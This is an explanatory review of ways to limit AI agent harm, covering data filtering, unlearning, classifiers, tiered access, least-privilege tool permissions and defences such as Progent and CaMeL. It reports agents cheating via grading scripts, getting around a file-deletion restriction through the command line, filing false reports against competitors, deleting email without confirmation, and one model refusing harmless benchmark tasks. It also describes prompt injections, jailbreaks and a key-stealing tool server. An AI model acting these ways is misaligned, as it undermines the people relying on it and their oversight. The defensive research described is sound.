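Few studies have examined undo tools. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found a mechanism for rolling back changes in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a way to reverse effects outside the system, such as payments.

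Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, graded 536 tools by how easily someone could reverse their actions, then applied a guard based on these grades to recorded agent runs. The guard held the relevant action for approval in all 29 attack runs they could assess, while a simpler rule that distinguished reading from writing did so in 18. The guard added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. These results support the idea that firms should know which actions they can reverse, but the study didn't test what happens when an agent has an undo tool.

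Waghmare and Sufi also found that recovery depends on what the system saved beforehand and what has changed since. An office assistant that deletes old email would therefore need to save a copy first. An undo tool could make a mistaken deletion less severe, but it wouldn't make the assistant less likely to attempt it, and it might make the manager less careful about approving it.

### Replacing a command line with narrow tools

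The number of tools an AI agent has can be a misleading measure of its power, because a single command line can do almost anything the computer's permissions allow. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared a command line with a catalog of 60 narrow tools for work at a simulated software company. An agent with the catalog can do much less than one with the command line, even though it has 59 more tools.

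During development, agents with a command line took answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts and read simulated coworkers' files instead of contacting them. Mak and colleagues blocked both shortcuts before the final tests but did not report how often agents had used them. Their study shows how a broad tool can enable cheating, but not how much narrow tools reduce it.

It does show that narrow tools can lower agents' performance. Agents limited to the catalog scored about 45% on the software company benchmark, compared with 67% to 69% for agents with a command line. On a second benchmark, which covered banking, consulting and legal work, the gap was only 5 to 7 points.

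*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) reports a smaller trade-off. In its baseline runs, agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool 40% of the time. Shortening the list of allowed tools cut this to zero, since agents can't choose tools they don't have, but task success fell by 10%.

Narrow tools don't reduce what an agent can do if it also keeps a broad tool. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes how developers at a software company restricted individual tools, such as one for deleting files. They found that an agent could get around the restriction by deleting files from the command line.

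### Why an extra option can help

Most of the experiments with reporting, asking and quitting give the agent a task it can't properly finish alone. If it keeps trying, it may guess, take a shortcut or do something worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this persistence to training that rewards agents for completing tasks. In their experiment, every unsafe request they detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it should stop.

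An extra tool gives the agent a legitimate option at that point. By asking the user, the agent may get what it needs to finish the task safely, as it did in the invoice example by looking up the supplier's verified account. Reporting or quitting leaves the task unfinished but is an acceptable way to end it. Gomez notes that after a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI similarly listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the contributing problems.

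However, the option has to be attractive as well as available. Gomez's agents could always have mentioned the broken test when they submitted their answers. Their reasoning or code comments expressed a concern about the tests in 44% of all runs, but their submissions did so in only 12%.

In the simple model of an agent that picks its highest-scoring action, a reporting tool changes nothing unless reporting scores higher than cheating. Instructions can raise the score for reporting. When agents had both the tool and the policy, their prompt included the sentence "Escalating a task is not considered failing to complete it." This may be why they filed more reports than agents with the tool alone, and why an option to quit on its own had so little effect in the study by Bonagiri and colleagues.

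By the same reasoning, these tools will probably do little against misuse or prompt injection, since neither a dishonest manager nor a hijacker has any use for them.

### Ignored channels and false reports

Some models hardly use the options they have. Gemini 3.5 Flash filed no reports in its 45 runs with both the tool and the policy. Llama 3.1 8B quit none of the 144 scenarios when it had an explicit list of situations in which it had to quit. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely escalated, so they added a monitor to the harness to prompt the model to review its remaining work when it seemed stuck. After they removed the obstacles, its task success rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. A firm would have to test whether its own model will use a channel.

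Agents can also escalate too early or write incomplete reports. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, some agents handed over problems that a second try would have solved. The agents' reports almost always named the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly described how far the agent had got and what it had checked. A manager who receives many such reports may stop reading them. Gomez's study can't show what would happen then, because its reporting tool returned an automatic receipt and no person replied during the run.

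A reporting tool becomes more dangerous when a report has automatic consequences. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated groups of agents that competed for attention on social media, for chatbot users or for fish. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and a single report removed the target. Half the agents came from a model the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code. In the social media and chatbot simulations, these agents filed false reports against competitors, and the system removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as badly behaved ones.

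Nobody had trained the agents to abuse the reporting system. Ye and Steinhardt made it more robust by tracking how reliable each agent was and increasing the penalty for repeated false reports. Their best version removed half as many good agents as the original did, and the same share of bad ones.

The office assistant's reporting channel could be much simpler, with each report going only to the manager and triggering no automatic action. If a report automatically froze a supplier's account, a planted email could get an honest supplier's account frozen by tricking the assistant into reporting that supplier.

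## Restricting what the model can do

A reporting tool helps an agent that is stuck, but it does little to stop a user who wants to cause harm. Developers who worry about such users usually try to limit the model itself. They can leave dangerous material out of its training data, suppress what it has already learned, train it to refuse, screen its inputs and outputs, or release it only to certain people. Limits imposed earlier in this sequence are harder for others to undo, but also harder for the developer to adjust.

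### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. If the text leaves out a dangerous subject, the model may never learn it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered.

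Their filter first searches each document for a list of technical terms. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and are kept. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labeled examples, then checks the rest and removes those that look dangerous. Filtering this way adds less than 1% to the computation needed for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

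O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a multiple-choice exam on biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this exam, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear decline.

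The filtered models also resisted tampering well. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred training steps. The filtered models held up through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. However, that attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a well-funded group could spend far more.

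The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use the missing facts if someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. An agent with a search tool might find such a text by itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring for a stronger model, which might also help the person interpret and combine the results.

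Teaching the models false biology as well brought no clear improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' exam scores.

These models were small and only had to answer questions, so the results don't show how filtering would affect a frontier model that plans and uses tools. When the study appeared, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their own data, but none had published precisely what they removed or how well it worked. Correcting a filter is also slow, because a developer who finds that it removed too much or too little may have to repeat much of the training.

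### Suppressing knowledge afterwards

Researchers call the attempt to remove knowledge from a finished model *unlearning*. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with one such method, circuit breaking. To scramble the model's processing of a dangerous topic, the developer trains small additions to the network so that its internal activations stay the same on a set of harmless texts but no longer resemble the originals on a set of harmful ones.

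When no one tampered with the models, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. Unlike filtering, it also made models do poorly when the prompt contained the answer. A likely reason is that filtering only keeps facts from the model, while circuit breaking disrupts how the model handles the whole topic.

But the suppressed knowledge quickly came back when O'Brien and colleagues trained the altered models further on ordinary encyclopedia text. A company that adapts such a model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 explanation by Jain and colleagues, who argued that this kind of training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. If so, a low exam score after unlearning doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone.

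Models with both safeguards resisted the widest range of attacks. None of the defenses withstood an attacker who first trained the model on the dangerous topic and then put the relevant passage in the prompt.

### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but it isn't designed to remove the knowledge needed to fulfill them. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, and then measures how many harmful requests it refuses and how many harmless ones it refuses by mistake. In the formula for expected harm, refusal training lowers the chance of an attempt but not the chance that an attempt succeeds. Strictly speaking, it therefore doesn't limit capability, although the result is much the same for a user who can't get past the refusals.

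Some users can get past a model's refusals, for example by rewording the request. Models also refuse less often once they have tools. With an open-weight model, a user can train the refusals away. According to O'Brien and colleagues, existing safety training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of such training.

Sometimes a model has no refusals to train away. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive cybersecurity and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the model refused none of the tasks, although it was only a few months behind leading American models in skill.

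### Screening requests and answers

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add classifiers, separate models that read its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes an unusual version in which a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replied when a user asked Fable 5 about certain topics. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had tuned them conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

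Safeguards that trigger in less than 5% of sessions can still raise many false alarms. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is dangerous and the safeguards trigger in 50. If they catch the dangerous one, the other 49 are mistakes. The real proportion could be quite different, since Anthropic has not published how many sessions are dangerous, but the share of false alarms grows as real attacks become rarer.

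The successor models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, have identical weights but different safeguards, so comparing them gives a rare direct measurement of how much safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes from Anthropic's own figures that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to security.

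Classifiers can also miss attacks. Soon after Fable 5 came out, a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, led the US government to impose export controls on the model. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned by July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real tries are unlikely to be independent, and a company can suspend an account that keeps trying. But the 99% figure is for one known technique, and we can't infer from it how well the classifier would block techniques that nobody has found yet.

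Safeguards can also fail in more ordinary ways. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months before anyone noticed. The fallback model, which takes over when the safeguards trigger, can also be a weak point. In Anthropic's own attack tests of the 5.1 models, paddo writes, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

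The advantage of a classifier is that its developer can change it without retraining the main model. Within weeks, Anthropic replaced the classifier that the jailbreak had defeated. It later changed Fable 5's biology safeguards, which substantially reduced false positives, according to the product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*.

### One model for two groups of users

A developer can also keep a model from general release. Anthropic at first let only a few organizations use its Mythos model, saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later it released a public version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

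Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current arrangement, in which the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organizations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification program. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms from the technical documentation that the only difference between the two is Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

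Whether this restricts capability or only access depends on whether the classifiers count as part of the system. The model has the same abilities in both products, but the classifiers make the system that Fable users reach less capable on some topics. For those users the arrangement works like a limit on capability, while for Anthropic and its verified customers it is a rule about who may use which abilities.

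This matters when someone gets around the rule. Someone who stole the model's weights would have all of Mythos's capabilities, because the classifiers run outside the model. An attacker who took over a verified customer's account would have them too, at least until Anthropic noticed. If Anthropic had kept the knowledge out of the training data, neither would have gained it.

Customer tiers also do nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats catastrophic harm from a misaligned model as more likely to come from use inside the company than outside it. For internal use, the company relies on separate measures, such as monitoring, sandboxes and its own blocking classifiers.

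However, tiered access lets some legitimate users avoid the safeguards' restrictions. A hospital's security team can apply to use Mythos, but applying would not help if the model had never learned what the team needed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. A company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, then let trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it. The limit on other users would then depend on keeping that tool from them.

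### Tools as part of capability

This proposal works because part of what a system can do depends on its tools. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early estimate of how much in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed improvements that developers make after initial training, including tools, better prompts and *scaffolding* (software that breaks a task into steps and feeds them to the model).

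Different improvements help with different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues measured them in a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a web browser raises a model's score as much as five times the training compute would have, the gain is 5. Most of the improvements they surveyed had a gain above 5 on the relevant benchmark and some exceeded 20. The additional training needed for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeats a figure of about 5 from a review of 16 methods.

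These numbers are for 2023 models, and Davidson and colleagues compiled them from other people's results. More recent tests still show large effects, though these haven't been converted to compute. Mak and colleagues, for example, found that agents did much worse at a software company's office work with only narrow tools than with a command line. A firm that removes a tool to restrict an agent's reach should therefore check whether the agent has become less reliable at its remaining work.

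The same effect makes limits on a model less secure than they look. A developer may test a model without tools and find that it fails at a dangerous task, but a customer may later connect it to better software. Davidson and colleagues warned that a wide range of people could enhance models this way, which would make the improvements hard to govern. In documentation of Anthropic's biology trial of Mythos 5.2, quoted by Mowshowitz, the teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tool use, not necessarily to the model's own ability. If so, the same model could do better with better tools.

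### Harm that needs no special skill

A major advantage of limiting a model's capability is that the limit doesn't depend on anyone setting the permissions correctly. If a model can't design a sophisticated cyberattack, someone who hijacks the office assistant can't get it to design one, even if the firm has mistakenly given the assistant an administrator account. The limit also works against a dishonest user and a model with aims of its own. But it can fail if a tool supplies what the model lacks, as the abstracts did in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues.

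Much of the harm that agents do, such as leaking a file or deleting email, requires no specialized knowledge. A developer can't filter the skills involved out of the training data without making the assistant useless, and a classifier trained to detect weapons research won't stop an ordinary bank transfer. Refusal training has a similar limit, since the models that Yang and colleagues tested still chose needlessly powerful tools for harmless requests after such training. Making the whole model weaker would probably lead to more mistakes.

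Limits on specific subjects make most sense where the harm would be very large, the necessary knowledge is unusual, and few people have a legitimate need for it. Some biology probably meets these conditions. Cybersecurity is a harder case, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, and ordinary programmers may set off the safeguards, as the Terminal-Bench result suggests. Even in biology, limits can have considerable drawbacks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed the company's strong biological safeguards among measures that had been very costly commercially. Amodei was defending the company against criticism and had a reason to stress its sacrifices, but the false positives in biology that Anthropic later reduced also suggest that the safeguards had drawbacks.

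### How long a lead lasts

A company can limit only its own models. If another developer releases a model with similar abilities and no safeguards, a malicious user can switch to that one.

*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In October 2026, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A May 2026 estimate put the average gap across general abilities at four months.

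The UK government's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The institute used its own tests and earlier open models than Epoch AI did (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro), so Epoch AI's slightly longer estimate doesn't mean the gap is widening again.

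Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that this progress defeats the purpose of withholding a model. Some evidence supports that view. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

"Moot" is too strong, though. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A half-year delay also has some value if defenders use it. Anthropic gave Mythos to organizations that maintain critical software so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. The value of the delay depends on how fast they can repair those flaws and get the repairs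 to users.

The delay is less useful where defenders can't use it to fix anything. A software company can release an update within days, but there is no comparable update for people's vulnerability to disease. For dangerous biology, it would help more if the developers of open-weight models filtered their own training data. Of all the methods here, filtering has the best evidence of still working after someone downloads the model. It protects the public only if nearly every developer of a capable open model adopts it, and the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the extra computing required, at least, would not be a serious obstacle.

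### When safety rests on limited ability

Risk can also stay low without anyone restricting models, when they are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic makes this kind of argument in its *Risk Report*, where its first claim about misalignment is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, broadly the ability to do harm without detection.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.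 Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

This is evidence that capability affects risk, not that deliberate restrictions work. The argument depends on limits that Anthropic's researchers are trying to overcome, so each more capable model weakens it a little, even if nothing else about the model gets worse.

A company needs tests that show what a model cannot do to know how much of the argument still holds, and these tests are running out. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. It based this partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic, because the test results alone were inconclusive.

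By November the judgment was less clear-cut. With much greater access to Anthropic's data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Thresholds are of limited use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed them. In the biology trial of Mythos 5.2, 27 of the 32 participants counted across two scenarios said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. No team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but objects that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have led to a different conclusion.

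As it becomes harder to argue that a model is safe because its abilities are limited, a company has to rely more on its safeguards and on evidence that the model is well aligned. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that this evidence was not strong enough to confidently rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

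## Restricting which tools and data an agent can reach

A firm that buys access to a model can't change how the developer trained it, but can decide which tools and data to connect it to. The usual guide is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its job needs, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. For a backup program, someone can work out in advance that it has to read every file and write to one disk.

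Often, the tools and data an agent needs become clear only during the task. Suppose the manager tells the office assistant to do whatever Alice's email asks. The assistant at first needs only to read that email, but may then need the calendar, some files or the payment account. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) traces the difficulty to agents that take requests in everyday language, choose tools as they go, work across several systems and read untrusted content. The untrusted content causes the most trouble, because the assistant learns which tools it needs from the email, where an attacker could also ask for more. The assistant can't do the job if the firm refuses every new permission, but granting them all would largely defeat the purpose of least privilege.

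A firm can restrict more than the list of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels, which might look like this for the office assistant:

| Level | Example of a restriction |
|---|---|
| Tool list | The assistant has no payment tool while it schedules meetings. |
| Call | It can use the payment tool only after it has matched an invoice to an order. |
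| Argument | It can pay only registered suppliers. |
| Data | The bank tool returns the balance but not the account history. |
| Delegation | A second agent that reads scanned invoices for it can't send email. |

### One payment, from request to log

Suppose the firm allows payments of up to €500 for invoices that match a purchase order, and only to the account listed in its supplier register. An invoice arrives for €480.

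1. **Request.** The model produces a call to the payment tool with the amount, the invoice number and the account printed on the invoice.
2. **Rule.** Ordinary software between the model and the tool, called an *enforcement point*, holds the call and compares it with the firm's rule.
3. **Decision.** The amount and the order are fine, but the register lists a different account. The software refuses the call and returns the reason to the model, which can look up the registered account or ask the manager.
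4. **Log.** The software records the call, the rule and the refusal, so the manager can later see that someone sent an invoice with the wrong account.

Restricting an agent's tools and data works only if every call passes through the component that enforces the limits, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. They also advised designers to refuse access unless a rule grants it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) puts the check inside the harness of a coding agent, which lets outside code block a tool call before it runs. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a proxy between the agent and the server that provides its tools.

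Developers may have to add such a check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks for building agents and found that they restrict which tools an agent has but by default don't authorize each call. Such a framework would let the firm give the assistant a payment tool or withhold it, but by default it wouldn't compare the account with the register.

The firm could instead write "pay only registered accounts" in the prompt. Instructions like this reduce overreach, but the model reads them alongside the rest of the prompt, including any text from an attacker, and may not follow them. Yan mentions an agent that began deleting a researcher's email after she had told it to confirm before acting. An enforced rule allows or blocks the same call every time, whatever the model has read. However, an instruction such as "ask me about anything unusual" can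 cover situations nobody knows how to express as a rule. A firm can use both, but it should rely on enforced rules to prevent losses it can't accept.

### Choosing the tools before the task

The simplest design gives each agent a fixed list of tools. A list that covers all of the agent's tasks will be too broad for most of them, so some systems choose a new list for each task.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of this restriction. The benchmark combines 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software with attackers' goals to produce 629 tests of prompt injection. One defence it tested was a *tool filter*. Before reading any untrusted data, the model chose the tools that the user's request required, and it could use only those tools afterwards.

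The filter lowered the attack success rate for GPT-4o to 7.5%. Without a defense, the same model had carried out the attacker's task in up to 47.7% of cases in a related test of different attack wordings. The filter worked because many of the user's tasks only involved reading, while the attacker needed to write or send something.

In 17% of the tests, however, the tools needed for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack, so even a perfect filter would have left the attack possible. The filter also fails when the agent can't choose its tools in advance, as with Alice's email.

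### Rules that change during the task

A rule on a tool's arguments can allow the tool for one purpose and block it for another. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write such rules for each task and update them as the agent gathers more information.

For Alice's email, the first rule might allow the assistant only to search for messages from Alice. Her message asks the assistant to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the manager's own chat account. Progent's language model then proposes rules that allow the assistant to read recent mail and post to the chat. Once the assistant has looked up the manager's account name, the model limits the chat rule to that account.

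Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

that is, if P′ allows nothing that P didn't. Any other change needs approval. A logic solver makes this comparison, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. If a planted instruction tricks the language model into proposing a rule that lets the assistant email a stranger, the solver classifies this as an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

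With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Progent also did better on AgentDojo than the tool filter, which ignores a tool call's arguments and so can only allow or block a tool completely.

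In these tests, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The reduction therefore came from the rules the language model wrote, and the guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval contributed little. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero, but the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a real reviewer would have few to read.

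*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which are easy to get wrong when people write them by hand. Progent also controls only tool calls, so it can't catch a false summary that a planted instruction makes the assistant give the manager.

### Permissions from existing accounts

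Many online services already use OAuth, a standard that lets an app act on a user's account without receiving the password. They divide access into *scopes*, such as permission to read a calendar or to edit it. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses these scopes to work out how much access an agent's plan requires. The agent submits its planned calls, MiniScope selects the scopes, and the user approves any that are new. MiniScope then checks every call and keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

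To select the scopes, MiniScope solves a small optimization problem:

minimize Σ cost(s) × x(s)

Here x(s) is 1 if the agent receives scope s and 0 otherwise. Each planned call must be permitted by at least one selected scope. A scope's weight is the number of operations it allows.

Suppose the assistant needs to read an event and list the available calendars. Scope A permits the first operation and four unrelated ones, and Scope B permits the second and four others, so each permits 5. Scope C permits both and five others, or 7 in all. Picking the narrowest scope for each call would give A and B, for a total of 10, while MiniScope would choose C. Such choices are common. In Google Calendar, an app can get permission for 24 of the 37 operations in more than one way.

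But the firm might prefer A and B if only C allowed the assistant to delete calendars. Neither option allows every operation the other does, so which one grants the "least" privilege depends on how the designer weighs the operations. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique.

MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the time agents took. Zhu and colleagues also used it to examine connectors, the software that links ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as only reading email, but it requested permissions that also covered changing and deleting it. The companies may have changed these settings since.

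The study did not measure attack success, so we can't compare MiniScope with Progent on it. Scopes are also coarse. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues note in *PAuth* that OAuth typically grants permission to transfer money in general, when the user's task may require only one transfer of $100 to Bob. They propose a system in which a request authorizes only the specific operations it implies.

### Manifests and sandboxes

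An agent's tools often come from outside developers, and a faulty or malicious tool can do damage even if the model behaves well. Many developers package tools as servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. These servers often run with all the privileges of the person who started them.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives each server a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders and web addresses. The server then runs in a sandbox that blocks all other access.

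One experiment used a server that tried to steal a private login key. Without a sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. With network access blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with access to the key file blocked, it couldn't read the key.

Bühler and colleagues then tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks from eight servers, partly stopped one and failed to stop five. Those five attacks either used only access that the server legitimately needed or did not target files, programs or the network. The sandbox added less than a millisecond to typical operations and up to about 0.4 seconds when a server started.

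Someone also has to write the manifests. Bühler and colleagues used language models to generate them for 296 popular servers and report 80.9% accuracy, as judged by the servers' developers. They asked about 96 servers, but most developers never replied, so the figure is based on about 21 responses. In a separate check of 48 servers, 28 generated manifests exactly matched the human-written ones. Most of the differences were permissions missing from the generated manifests, which would be more likely to break a tool than to expose the user.

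The coding agents Claude Code and Codex both combine permission rules with a sandbox, according to Yan, although Codex sandboxes only its own command tool.

### Tracking where data came from

Allowing an agent to pay only registered suppliers doesn't stop an attacker from influencing which supplier it pays, or how much. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and others, addresses this by separating the agent's plan from the data it reads.

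One language model sees the manager's request but not the untrusted data, and writes a short program. For an invoice, the program might extract the amount, find the supplier's account in the register and make the payment. A second model reads the invoice and extracts the amount, but has no tools. Text planted in the invoice could change the amount, but it couldn't add a step that emails the firm's files to someone.

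CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and a policy uses this record to allow or deny each tool call, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The firm could require the account number to come from the register. If the program then tried to use one from the invoice, CaMeL would refuse the payment, even if the number looked normal.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialized agents under a coordinator and ran 949 attacks on each model. They used CaMeL without data policies, so the results show only the effect of separating plan from data. They measured task completion in runs without attacks.

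| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

The completion rates for Claude Fable 5 exclude more than half of the tasks because the model often refused harmless ones. It may have refused them because it recognized the benchmark.

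Average attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, but every model completed fewer tasks. Most failures occurred because CaMeL must plan before it sees any data. If an invoice mentions a credit note in another folder, an ordinary agent can find it, but CaMeL can do so only if its plan already allowed for it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on the original AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. In the newer test with several agents, this is fair only for the strongest models, and even GPT-5.5 completed 13 fewer of the 97 tasks.

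CaMeL clearly reduced the work GPT-5.5 completed and had no measurable benefit, since none of the attacks worked without it. The defense could still help against stronger attacks, which Peters-Gill and colleagues warn the benchmark may lack. They cite a large public competition in which every frontier model was vulnerable to some attacks. A company has to decide whether protection against attacks outside the benchmark is worth the lost work.

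Protecting each agent separately also didn't fully protect the group. When one agent included untrusted data in its instructions to another, the second agent treated the whole message as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. No attack then succeeded against any model, but GPT-5.5's task completion fell further, to 66.0%.

### Dangerous combinations

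In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" for AI agents: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect private data and send it to the attacker. If it lacks any one of them, this kind of theft fails. In the case of the stolen key, blocking either the file or the network was enough to prevent the theft.

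Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, turns this into a design rule. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, can access sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate externally. The third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions such as deleting a file.

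By either standard, the mix of tools matters more than their number. An assistant with 30 tools for searching the firm's own records has access to private data but lacks the other two elements if outsiders can't write to those records and it can't send anything out. An assistant with only three tools, for reading incoming mail, opening confidential files and sending messages, has the whole trifecta. This is the idea behind the minimal unsafe sets in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, applied to one kind of harm.

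A single product often combines parts of the trifecta. In the manifests that Bühler and colleagues generated, 74.1% of tool servers needed to read files and 83.1% needed outgoing network access, so at least 57.2% needed both. A firm that connected one of the servers needing both to an assistant that reads email from strangers could complete the trifecta with a single installation, depending on which files and addresses the firm allowed.

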